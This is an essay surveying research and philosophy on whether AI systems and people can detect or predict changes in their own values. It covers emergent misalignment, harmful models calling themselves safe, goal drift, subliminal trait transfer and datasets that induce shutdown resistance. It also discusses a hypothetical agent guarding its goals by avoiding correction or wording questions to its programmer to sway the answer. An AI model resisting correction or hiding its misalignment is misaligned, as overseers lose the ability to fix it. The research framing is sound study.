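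The other 31% caught both, which is more than chance would explain. If people detected fewer than half of all reversals, and catching one made a person no more likely to catch the other, fewer than 25% would have caught both. So some people must have been better at noticing reversals than others, perhaps because they cared more about the issues or read more carefully.

Some participants who said nothing may have noticed but been too polite to object, or assumed they had misread the question. Even so, the experiment shows that people can give good reasons for a moral opinion they did not hold a minute earlier, so fluent reasons are weak evidence that an opinion is long-standing.

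A false record of a person's choice may also change their preference to match it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes show a stronger preference seconds later for the option that was swapped in for their choice. If someone could edit the log an agent uses to check its values, the agent could likewise come to hold the false values recorded there.

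### Opinions and terminal values

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, meaning favorable or unfavorable opinions about particular things, and attitudes can change without any change in terminal values. Spanking is a means, so a mother who changes her mind about whether it works may still have the same goal, which is for her son to grow up well. Likewise, a student who turned against busing might have cared about fair schools throughout and changed their mind after learning something about bus journeys.

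None of these studies could apply the test for value change, so they don't show whether people's terminal values changed or only what they wanted as a means to something else. Schwartz's values are more promising because they are broad and people may want them for their own sake, but people's ratings of them can still change when their terminal values don't. For example, a man who rates wealth as less important after paying off his house may have wanted money only for the house.

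The moral principles in the study by Hall and colleagues probably come closest to terminal values, but the researchers changed the participants' answer sheets without first changing what they valued. The study shows that people can fail to notice a false account of their principles, but not that they would fail to notice if they stopped caring about their children.

People might well notice a change of that size, since daily life reminds them of their deepest concerns. But the busing students misremembered their earlier opinions even though they had written them down, and few people write down what they want for its own sake. A gradual change in a terminal value could therefore be harder to detect than a change of opinion about busing.

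The evidence suggests that people often underestimate how much their ratings of their values and personality will change, and that they are especially likely to overlook changes they would regret. The size of the error is uncertain, because the most striking figures come from comparisons that count honest uncertainty as error and noise as change. The evidence that people misremember their earlier opinions after being persuaded is more direct, because researchers could check those memories against the original answers. Someone may therefore feel that her values have always been the same either because they have or because she has forgotten the old ones.

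## What language models can tell about changes in themselves

Researchers can save a copy of a language model, fine-tune another copy on data they have chosen, and ask both the same question thousands of times. They can't do this with people, whose earlier values they can study only through the answers those people gave at the time.

These studies measure a disposition, meaning how often a model behaves in a certain way under certain conditions. A model that gives dangerous advice in most tests is disposed to give it, but harming people may not be its goal. It might have learned to imitate a kind of text in which such advice is common, or it might have no lasting goals. To establish that harm is a terminal value, a test would have to show that the model chooses different means in different situations because each causes harm, and few tests check for this. A model might therefore report a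 disposition correctly but be unable to report a terminal value.

### Describing a trained habit

An agent that wants to foresee a change in its values has to know its current values. Jan Betley and colleagues tested a simpler ability, describing one's own habits, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making high-risk choices or writing code with security flaws, but never described the habit in words. According to Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, the models could describe the habit afterwards without examples in the conversation. For example, a model trained to make high-risk choices could say that it liked risk.

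The models might have described themselves correctly by examining their own habits. But fine-tuning may also have changed their persona, the character that a model's answers tend to express. A reckless character will gamble and also call itself reckless, so a model answering in that character would describe itself correctly without introspection.

A small follow-up by Cocola (2025) found some support for this second explanation. Models trained on the original kind of economic choice described themselves fairly accurately, but models trained on lotteries did so less accurately. Cocola suggests that self-awareness may depend on the structure of the training data and on a shift in persona. One fine-tuned model also became more likely to choose "alternative conspiracy media" in multiple-choice tests, although its training data never mentioned conspiracy theories. This preference would suit a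 generally reckless character, but it doesn't follow from a liking for risk.

A belief that a model learns while playing a role can persist outside that role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned a belief while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers tested ten models without that role, including as a standard AI assistant, the model in every case still chose the trained belief more often than chance. But stating the belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the effects on behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. So a test of behavior alone may not distinguish a lasting change from a temporary instruction.

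### Detecting an injected thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add that pattern while the model is working on something else. Lindsey told models that he might do this, did it on some trials but not others, and asked whether they noticed anything.

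A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), gives the full wording of such a test. The researcher tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought about a particular word and asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the word is. A model that always answered yes would be wrong on every trial without an injection.

Lindsey found that models can sometimes tell when he has injected a concept and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injected concept of capital letters immediately, which suggests that it hadn't inferred the injection from its own earlier words. Some other models did the same less often. Lindsey warns that parts of their descriptions, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question.

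These models had some access to their internal states, but only to those active at the time. A model's lasting values are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and affect thousands of conversations. A woman may notice that she is thinking about the sea without noticing that she has stopped caring about money over the past five years. Lindsey also told the models what to look for, but nobody warns the paperclip controller to check its goal when it starts reading maintenance records.

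### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

A model can also predict its own behavior correctly because it knows how AI assistants usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated this general knowledge from self-knowledge. The researchers ran nine tests of behavior on twelve models, counting three recent models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The researchers asked the model to predict this rate for each subject, since it might, for example, give in more often on law than on chemistry.

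They measured how well the predictions matched behavior as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were no help. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the model's answers with predictions from other sources.

| What the model saw | Match when it predicted its own behavior | Match for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
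| Its own record in similar situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model, shown the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 (other models' average answer about themselves) |

The models' answers about themselves correlated with their own behavior (0.27) hardly better than with the behavior of other models (0.25). The researchers got a higher correlation (0.53) by averaging the other models' behavior instead of asking the model about itself. The recent models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not describe their own behavior noticeably more accurately than smaller ones did.

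The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. An agent with this bias would tend to miss the changes it would most want to prevent, much as students failed to predict that some of their values would decline.

On some tests, the models behaved so alike that there was little distinctive about each one to predict. When they answered exam questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model. On tests of whether an AI agent follows company policy, the figure was as high as 97%, but the models still predicted their own behavior poorly. However, these tasks were long, and the models saw only how each one began.

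A stronger objection is that knowing what one values differs from knowing how often one acts on it. A woman who values honesty may not know whether she lies more often about her age or her weight. A model could likewise have a goal and describe it correctly, yet fail to rank school subjects by how often it gives in. Blandfort and Pawar's results are therefore weak evidence that models don't know their own values, but better evidence that a model can't easily predict its own conduct, which an agent must do to tell how an action will change it.

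Other studies also find little special self-knowledge. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. The models had some skill but made systematic mistakes. Training improved three model families, though perhaps not by giving them special access to their own decision process. According to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a model trained to predict whether many different models would answer correctly did as well for other models as for itself.

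*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests a reason. Standard training rewards a model for knowledge of the world or for good answers, but never for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 70B had to edit the details of a house just enough to change its own verdict about the price. Only 21% of its edits worked, compared with 23% when the researchers told it to predict its response to each edit first.

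Earlier work, from 2024, was more encouraging. Researchers fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, and each model did this better than a second model trained on the same facts about it. Blandfort and Pawar think the two findings are compatible. A model computes a single answer when it responds, so it may learn to report that computation. But it does not compute in any one conversation how often it will give in to users over many.

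### Harmful models that call themselves harmful

Researchers can test whether a model detects changes in itself by studying one that training has just altered. In another paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Vaugrante and colleagues produced the effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, using either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked 320 provocative questions and kept the most harmful of ten answers to each. They also had the models rate themselves in four ways, one of which was to answer an unrelated question in one language to indicate that they were harmless and in another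 to indicate that they were harmful.

The self-ratings broadly followed the behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. The averages below are on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Stage | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
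| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The second row is worrying because the trivia models rated themselves nearly harmless while still giving many harmful answers. The correct answers reduced their self-ratings by 0.48 but their harmfulness by only 0.28. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts only the worst of ten answers. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, since the largest one became almost as harmless as before. But a developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings to decide when to stop the repair would have stopped too early.

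These models described their present state without detecting that it had changed. A model that calls itself harmful today may believe that it always has been. Vaugrante and colleagues could see the change because they had also questioned the earlier versions. An altered model would need a record of its earlier answers to detect the change on its own.

### Harmful models that call themselves safe

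Some altered models don't recognize even their present state. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material. They showed each version 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a harmful AI and one of a safe AI, and asked which it resembled more.

The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and advice to take up extreme sports chose the harmful AI 96–100% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the safe AI every time. But in ten attempts at each test question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The versions trained on bad security and legal advice were therefore about as harmful as the versions that chose the harmful AI.

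The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to give. The version trained on insecure code recognized its harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. The version trained on financial advice recognized 99% of its harmful answers. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern less strongly.

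One explanation is that the models that describe themselves as harmful are answering in character. Training on dangerous financial advice makes the model more like a malicious character, and a malicious character will say that it is malicious. Training on the other three datasets may change the model's behavior without changing how it describes itself. A preliminary look at the models' activations fits this explanation, because the pattern associated with harmful behavior was almost unrelated to the one associated with a harmful self-description.

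The models that called themselves safe still had some awareness of their misalignment. When asked to rate it from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully misaligned, they gave themselves 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model gave itself 0.04. A developer who had the original model's answers could have noticed the difference, but an altered model that saw only its own rating of 0.3 would probably have concluded that it was fairly safe.

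An altered model's descriptions of itself can also spread the alteration to other models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) collected self-descriptions from a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after learning unpopular tastes in art. Unaltered models trained on those descriptions also became misaligned, at slightly higher rates than the model that wrote them.

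### Goals that drift during a task

A model's behavior can also change without training, because the model responds to everything in its context, the text of the conversation or task so far. Rauno Arike and colleagues studied this in *Technical Report* (2025) and called it goal drift. They gave an agent a goal in its instructions, then either put it in an environment with competing goals or had it pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the first. They compared its later choices with those of an agent that had faced no such pressure.

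All the agents Arike and colleagues tested showed some drift, although some kept to their goal much better than others. The drift was stronger when tasks were long, when the agent had to adapt, and when something in the environment pushed against its goal. One cause seems to be that agents copy patterns more as their context grows. An agent that has spent 200 steps buying supplies may go on buying them because its record shows it doing so, even though it was told to make a profit. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which uses Arike and colleagues' published code, argues that pressure from the context can undermine the goals of newer agents too.

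*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines a similar effect on opinions. In its notation, a belief shift is a change from

P(*y* | *x*, nothing) to P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where *x* is a question, *y* is the model's answer and *c* is the text that has built up beforehand. The researchers measured actions in the same way, so they could compare what a model said with what it did. Sometimes another agent was deliberately trying to persuade the model. At other times the model was only reading or doing research.

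Drift of this kind is probably not a change in terminal values, because the model's weights stay the same. The original behavior should return in a new conversation with the same instructions. Arike and colleagues' agents got their goals from their instructions, and they might have adopted those goals because they wanted to follow instructions. But an agent that works for months without starting a new conversation would keep acting on the drifted goal. If its developers later trained it on records of that work, the drift could enter its weights.

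In 2024, James Lucassen and colleagues also described how an agent's aim could change during a long task. The agent sometimes has to step back and ask whether its current step is still worth taking. If it ranks its priorities differently when it steps back, it may return to the task with a different aim. This idea resembles Herd's argument that an agent can change its goals by reasoning about them. In the group's preliminary tests, on models much less capable than today's, the more capable ones stepped back more readily and had less stable preferences.

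### Asking a model to predict its own training

Few experiments have asked a model to predict how fine-tuning will change it. Models can reason about what retraining would do to their values when people tell them it is coming, but, like Gandhi with his labeled pill, they already know that their values might change. A test of foresight would show the model the training data and let it work out the effect itself.

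One preliminary experiment came close to this. Researchers collected 100 kinds of slightly harmful advice, on subjects such as careers and money. They fine-tuned copies of a model on one kind and recorded how those copies answered questions about another. Then they trained the original model to predict those answers after seeing only a few examples of the fine-tuning data.

A model with 4 billion weights learned to predict how harmful its answers would become, and it beat simpler prediction methods even on kinds of advice it hadn't been trained on. A model with 0.5 billion weights didn't beat them. The researchers also wanted to test more surprising side effects, but they couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. Their result therefore covers a change that a person might have guessed, since a model that learns to give bad career advice will naturally give bad financial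 advice too.

Reading data can mislead a model about how training on that data would change it. Training on insecure code makes some models broadly harmful, but only seeing the code in a prompt does not. If the controller put a few maintenance records in its prompt and found that it still wanted paperclips, it might nevertheless lose that goal when it trained on the same records.

Training a model to predict its own behavior can make those predictions out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behavior they were predicting. For example, a model that gives in to users 30% of the time might learn to predict 30%, while the same training reduces the actual rate to 20%. Developers could measure the new rate and train the model again, but each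 round might change the behavior further.

Reasoning can also change a model's judgement without training, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task that measures whether a model can predict this. The model reads an ethical dilemma and, before reasoning about it, estimates how likely it will be to choose each action afterwards. The researchers separately ask for its immediate judgement. A model that always repeated that judgement as its forecast would be right whenever reasoning left the judgement unchanged.

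Predictions about AI can also change the AI that learns from them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but remained after further training. A model trained on many gloomy predictions about AI may therefore help make them true.

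### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the training data carefully would help a model only if the data contained some sign of the change. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the data seems to contain no such sign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains how it works. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. It produces only more numbers. When they fine-tune another model, the student, on those numbers, the student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal and starts making cat jokes.

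Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and another team found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. A student model that searched the lists for references to animals before training would find none. The opinions that Liu and colleagues' smaller models picked up from their teachers are a similar case.

The effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. If that is right, an agent that learns in some other way might not be affected. However, OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes its models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the explanation applies to those models.

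A student model that names the cat as its favorite animal may have come to value cats, or it may only be more likely to produce words connected with cats. Researchers could learn more by giving it tasks in which helping cats would interfere with another goal.

### Persona vectors

Developers can look for a coming change inside the model as well as in the data. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method called persona vectors, based on the finding that a personality trait often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. To find the direction for flattery, for example:

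1. Describe the trait, such as telling users what they want to hear.
2. Use the description to generate instructions that encourage flattery, instructions that discourage it, and questions on which the two would lead to different answers.
3. Have the model answer the questions under both sets of instructions, and record its activations.
4. Average the activations for the flattering answers, average those for the other answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

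The result is the persona vector *v*. Suppose for simplicity that activations consist of two numbers instead of thousands. If the flattering answers average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0), which means that only the first number tracks flattery.

To score training data before using it, developers compare each answer in the data with the answer the model would give by itself. The score is the average over all examples of

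(*a*_data − *a*_own) · *v* / |*v*|

where *a*_data and *a*_own are the activations for the two answers, and |*v*| is the length of the vector. If an answer in the data has activations (2.5, 4) and the model's own answer has (1.5, 2), the difference is (1, 2). Its component along *v* is 1, so this example would push the model towards flattery. Subtracting the model's own answer is important because some questions, such as a request for a compliment, produce flattering answers from almost any model. Only the difference tells the developers what training would add.

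The method requires someone to name the trait first, so developers who score the data for flattery, dishonesty and cruelty will learn nothing about a growing interest in keeping machines running. Even if they thought of that interest, it would be hard to measure as a terminal value. They would need one group of answers from a controller that wants running machines for their own sake and another from a controller that wants them in order to make paperclips. The two controllers would usually say the same things, so subtracting one group's average from the other's would leave very little.

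*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers broader values than a single trait such as flattery. It examines when training a model on data that expresses certain values will also change behavior that expresses different ones. This is closer to the controller's problem, since the controller's records express a concern for reliable machines and training on them could change its concern for paperclips.

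### What outsiders can predict from the data

A person or another AI system can also read the training data and guess its effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI systems to search for data that makes this difficult. Each set of about 150 questions and answers looked like ordinary training data but changed a model's behavior in a way that readers wouldn't expect. One set consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving.

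They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the sets and choose which of the eight behaviors each would produce. The final results cover 21 researchers and 64 sets. Many sets produced more than one behavior, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system, 86%.

The 86% overstates what the AI system understood. In 57% of cases, it named the behavior that the set was designed to produce, compared with 21% for people and 12.5% for random guessing. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the sets happened to produce. A forecaster who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have scored roughly as well as the human experts.

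Both the people and the AI system also had a list of eight possible answers, which nobody has when preparing real training data. But Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that were hard to predict, so ordinary data may be easier to predict, though it can still cause surprises. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that training data meant to teach business skills had made the model less honest.

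Ye and colleagues found their sets by training one small model, and 72% of the sets produced the same side effect in all five of the other models they tried. Developers could therefore test data on a small model before using it on a large one. This works less well for the sets that had fooled every AI reader, where developers most need a test, because only 53% of those affected all five models. Some sets also failed to produce the same effect when the researchers repeated the training, so a single trial on a copy can miss a side effect that the real training will cause, or show one that it won't.

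*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a task closer to what a developer needs. An AI system reads a dataset and estimates the probability that training a given model on it would noticeably increase a fault such as deception or flattery. Its forecasts were much better than chance, and better than those of a simple forecaster that used data on how weaker models behaved after the same training. The researchers still don't consider the forecasts reliable enough for deciding what to train on.

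More information doesn't always improve a forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked AI systems to predict a much simpler result of training, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. In one run the loss had fallen to 0.625 and would end at 0.526. When Claude Opus 5 saw only the curve so far, it predicted 0.535. When it also saw the training setup, including that the model would go through the data ten times, it predicted 0.210. It expected the model to memorize the text, which was reasonable, but it greatly overestimated how much this would lower the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol made better use of the same information and predicted 0.529.

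To test whether outsiders foresee a change better than the model itself, researchers would have to give both the same data and ask what training on it would do. In the closest comparison so far, which concerned present behavior, Blandfort and Pawar's outside model made better use of a model's record than the model did. If this also holds for training, the controller should have another system read the maintenance records. That system's forecast would also avoid the bias towards flattering answers about oneself, although the controller would still have to specify which goals to look for.

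## Whether suspecting a change means being already at risk

The controller may suspect the maintenance records even if it can't forecast what they will do to its goal. An agent suspects an action when it thinks there is a real chance that the action will change its terminal values but doesn't know that it will. People sometimes treat such a suspicion as an admission. For example, if a man avoids a book because it might change his outlook, his friends may say he must already half agree with it. The claim that anyone who suspects a change is already at risk can mean three things, each with its own premises.

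### Three readings of the claim

On the evidential reading, suspicion is a sign that the agent's values can change.

1. An agent usually suspects an action because it has noticed something, such as a warning or the effect on others.
2. Agents notice such things more often when the action could change their values than when it couldn't.
3. So an agent's suspicion is evidence that the action could change its values.

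On the causal reading, the suspicion helps to bring the change about.

1. To suspect that it will adopt a new value, an agent has to consider that value.
2. Considering a value can lead an agent to adopt it.
3. So an agent that suspects the change is already exposed to it.

On the attraction reading, fear of an argument shows sympathy with it.

1. An agent fears an argument only if it expects the argument to persuade it.
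2. It expects this only if part of it already finds the argument persuasive.
3. So an agent that fears an argument has already begun to change.

Suppose the label on Gandhi's pill is smudged, and he thinks there is an even chance that it is the one that would make him want to kill people. The evidential reading is correct here, because the smudged warning is some evidence that the pill would change his values. But he is in danger only if he takes it. Similarly, a woman with a peanut allergy is in danger only if she eats peanuts, and she is less likely to eat them if she knows about the allergy. Suspicion can therefore be evidence that an agent is vulnerable and also make the agent safer.

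The other two readings are wrong about the pill. Thinking about it has no chemical effect on Gandhi, and he is not tempted to murder. He fears the pill as he would fear a brain injury. Either reading could be right only about changes that work through thought, such as those a book might cause.

### A believer and a book

Suppose a religious woman refuses to read a well-known attack on her faith. If she skimmed the first chapter and found that she couldn't answer it, the attraction reading fits her. But she may know only that three friends read the book and then left her church. She hasn't seen its arguments, so no part of her can find them persuasive. She is predicting her own reaction from what happened to people like her. She might also avoid the book because she considers its author a skilled deceiver, just as people avoid salesmen whose pitches they expect to be dishonest and effective.

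Asking what would remove her fear can help tell these cases apart. If she would be willing to read the book after learning that her friends had left for other reasons, her fear came from their example. If she would still avoid it, the attraction explanation becomes more plausible.

C. S. Lewis remarked in his memoir *Surprised by Joy* (1955) that a young man who wants to remain a sound atheist can't be too careful about what he reads. He was describing his own youth, though the remark can sound like a taunt based on the attraction reading. He had enjoyed the Christian authors George MacDonald and G. K. Chesterton while he was an unbeliever, and by his own account he was at risk without suspecting it. He was writing as a convert, so he may have given those books more importance than they had at the time.

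Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670) contains an example that counts against the causal reading. Pascal argues that believing in God is a good bet, then imagines a reader who accepts the argument and still can't believe. This reader has considered faith carefully and even wants it, but considering it hasn't changed him. Pascal advises him to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, and expects regular practice to bring about belief, much as going to church every Sunday changed Alice.

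The causal reading is more plausible when considering a change itself exposes the agent to it. The religious woman can't judge an argument fairly without following its steps, and following them may convince her. But she can suspect the book from its reputation alone, without taking this risk.

A system that learns from what it reads has less protection against such a change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, so training on a warning that AI systems lose their goals could make a model more likely to lose its own. A model's own suspicions could have the same effect if its developers later trained it on records of its reasoning.

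### How often a suspicion is right

The evidential reading doesn't specify how strong the evidence is. Suppose the controller will consider 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 would change its terminal values. Its alarm catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action would change its values | 90 | 10 | 100 |
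| Action is harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged action is dangerous is

90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

The alarm raises the probability that an action is dangerous about 89-fold, from 0.01%. But more than 99% of alarms are false, because harmless actions are so common that the 1% of them that trigger the alarm far outnumber the dangerous actions. If the alarm stays silent, the risk falls to about 1 in 99,000 but doesn't disappear.

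The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If 10,000 of the million would change the controller's values, the same alarm would sound 18,900 times and be correct 9,000 times, or about 48% of the time. Nobody knows how common such actions are for AI systems, so even an agent that knew its alarm's exact error rates couldn't tell how likely a given alarm was to be correct.

A suspicion that is usually wrong may still justify refusing an action. In the earlier example, the controller would risk 100 paperclips to gain 5 if the chance of losing its goal was below 5%, but it would risk 10,000 for the same gain only if the chance was below 0.05%. A flagged action has only a 0.9% chance of making the controller lose its goal, so the controller should take it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

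Obeying the alarm mostly delays the loss of the controller's goal rather than preventing it. If the dangerous actions come in random order, a controller without an alarm loses its goal after about 9,900 actions on average. A controller that refuses every flagged action takes about 90,000 on average to reach one of the ten dangerous actions that the alarm missed. These estimates also assume that each change comes from a single action, so the alarm would not protect against gradual drift below its threshold.

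A second signal can reduce the number of false alarms. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, combines several measures of drift. Suppose the controller adds a second alarm as accurate as the first, the two alarms' errors are independent, and the controller acts only when both sound. They catch 81 dangerous actions and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so about 45% of warnings are correct. But the controller now misses 19 dangerous actions instead of 10. Real signals would probably help less, because two measures of drift may well err on the same changes.

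### Refusing to look

The simplest response to a suspicion is to stay away from whatever caused it. In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a puzzling argument that this is reasonable for beliefs. Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in print in 1973. Suppose a woman knows that her brother didn't commit a theft, because he was with her at the time.

1. She knows that he is innocent.
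2. So she knows that any evidence of his guilt is misleading, since it supports something false.
3. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
4. So she should disregard any evidence of his guilt that ever turns up.

Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox. The premises look harmless, but *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* contrasts the paradox's conclusion with the strong intuition that ignoring evidence is always wrong. Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If the police show the woman a photograph of her brother at the scene, she may no longer know that he is innocent, in which case she doesn't know that the photograph is misleading either.

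This leaves a gap, because she can act before the evidence arrives. While she still knows that her brother is innocent, she can resolve never to look at any photographs. Some philosophers therefore reject the second step, that knowing a fact puts her in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. The philosopher Rodrigo Borges also argues that the version Kripke published in 2011 doesn't work.

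Whatever the right solution is, her resolution would protect her belief just as well if the belief were false. If she has mixed up the dates and her brother wasn't with her that evening, she will never find out.

A controller can refuse a change in values without ignoring evidence. For example, it can turn down an upgrade that would make it want staples, because wanting paperclips is not a belief that the upgrade could refute. The problem arises when the same source provides information and also changes values, as the maintenance records do. The controller could ask another system to read the records and send back only a repair schedule, but it would then miss anything useful that the other system left out.

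An agent that avoids information can also prevent people from correcting it. Armstrong considers an agent that learns its values from people and could ask its programmer whether to take some action. If it can predict how the answer will change its values, it may decide not to ask, or word the question to get a different answer. Doing so protects the agent's present goal, but the programmer loses a chance to repair it.

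### Tying one's own hands

An agent can also accept the influence and limit what its later self can do. The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of planning in the 1950s, in work on people whose way of discounting the future leads them to abandon their own plans. Economists now call such a person naive if he expects to keep to his plan, and sophisticated if he foresees that he won't and plans accordingly.

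In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander describes a man playing a computer game who wants to be in bed by midnight. Suppose he counts anything in the future at half its value, ten more minutes of play are worth 6 to him, and the sleep he would lose is worth 10 to him in the morning. Early in the evening both are in the future, so he compares 3 with 5 and plans to stop at midnight. At midnight the play is immediate, so he compares 6 with 5 and carries on. He makes the same comparison at 12:10 and is still playing at dawn. A sophisticated player would foresee this and might ask a friend to switch off the router at midnight.

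In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax so that the song can't lure them, and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. He hears the song and survives because the ropes prevent him from acting on what it makes him want.

His plan worked because he knew what the song would do and which action to prevent. He also left the ropes to people the song couldn't affect, and his desire to go to the sirens faded once the ship had passed. The controller might have none of these advantages. If the records change its goal permanently, its restraints have to hold for as long as it exists, even though it is a capable agent looking for a way out of them. It would do better to leave a saved version of itself with its engineers and ask them to restore that version if it stops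 wanting paperclips.

### Stopping at five pills

Alexander also adapts the story of Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity, and a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. The same person then offers him another $1 million to take a second pill.

Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to fall to 95% but no further. At 95% he is a slightly different man, who cares a little less about pacifism and is willing to fall to 90%. If every later Gandhi accepts another five-point drop, a naive Gandhi who plans to stop at five pills ends up as a murderer. Each Gandhi accepts the result of his own step, but the original would have rejected the final result.

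Alexander's solution is a fixed stopping point. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is arbitrary, but it becomes special once Gandhi has committed to it. He finishes with $5 million and 95% of his reluctance. His changed self would like to make a new commitment at 90%, so the original commitment must be one he can't simply replace.

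One reader suggested treating the whole series of pills as a single decision. If the original Gandhi knows that each later version will reason as he does, taking the first pill amounts to taking them all, so he should refuse it. That conclusion is too strong if the later versions can also look ahead. Suppose each pill removes one point, and every Gandhi takes as much money as he can without ending up more than five points below his present level.

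1. At 5 points or fewer, he takes all the remaining pills, because even 0 is within five points.
2. At 6 points, he sees that one more pill would lead to 0, a drop of six, so he stops.
3. At 7 to 11 points, he can safely continue, because he knows that he will stop at 6.
4. At 12 points, one more pill would lead to 6, again a drop of six, so he stops.
5. By the same reasoning he also stops at 18, 24 and every further multiple of 6, up to 96.

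The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and stops at 96 points with $4 million, without swearing an oath. But he needs to know very precisely what his later selves would accept. If each of them would accept a drop of at most four points, the stopping points would be the multiples of 5, and since 100 is one of them, he should refuse the first pill. An oath that a friend enforces requires much less self-knowledge, because he only has to know how far he is willing to fall and count the pills.

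An agent that learns from ordinary work would find even this difficult. Gandhi takes his pills one at a time and knows how much of his reluctance each one removes. The controller could promise to stop after five batches of records, but it doesn't know whether a batch will remove 1% of its concern for paperclips or all of it.

### Who judges a trial on a copy

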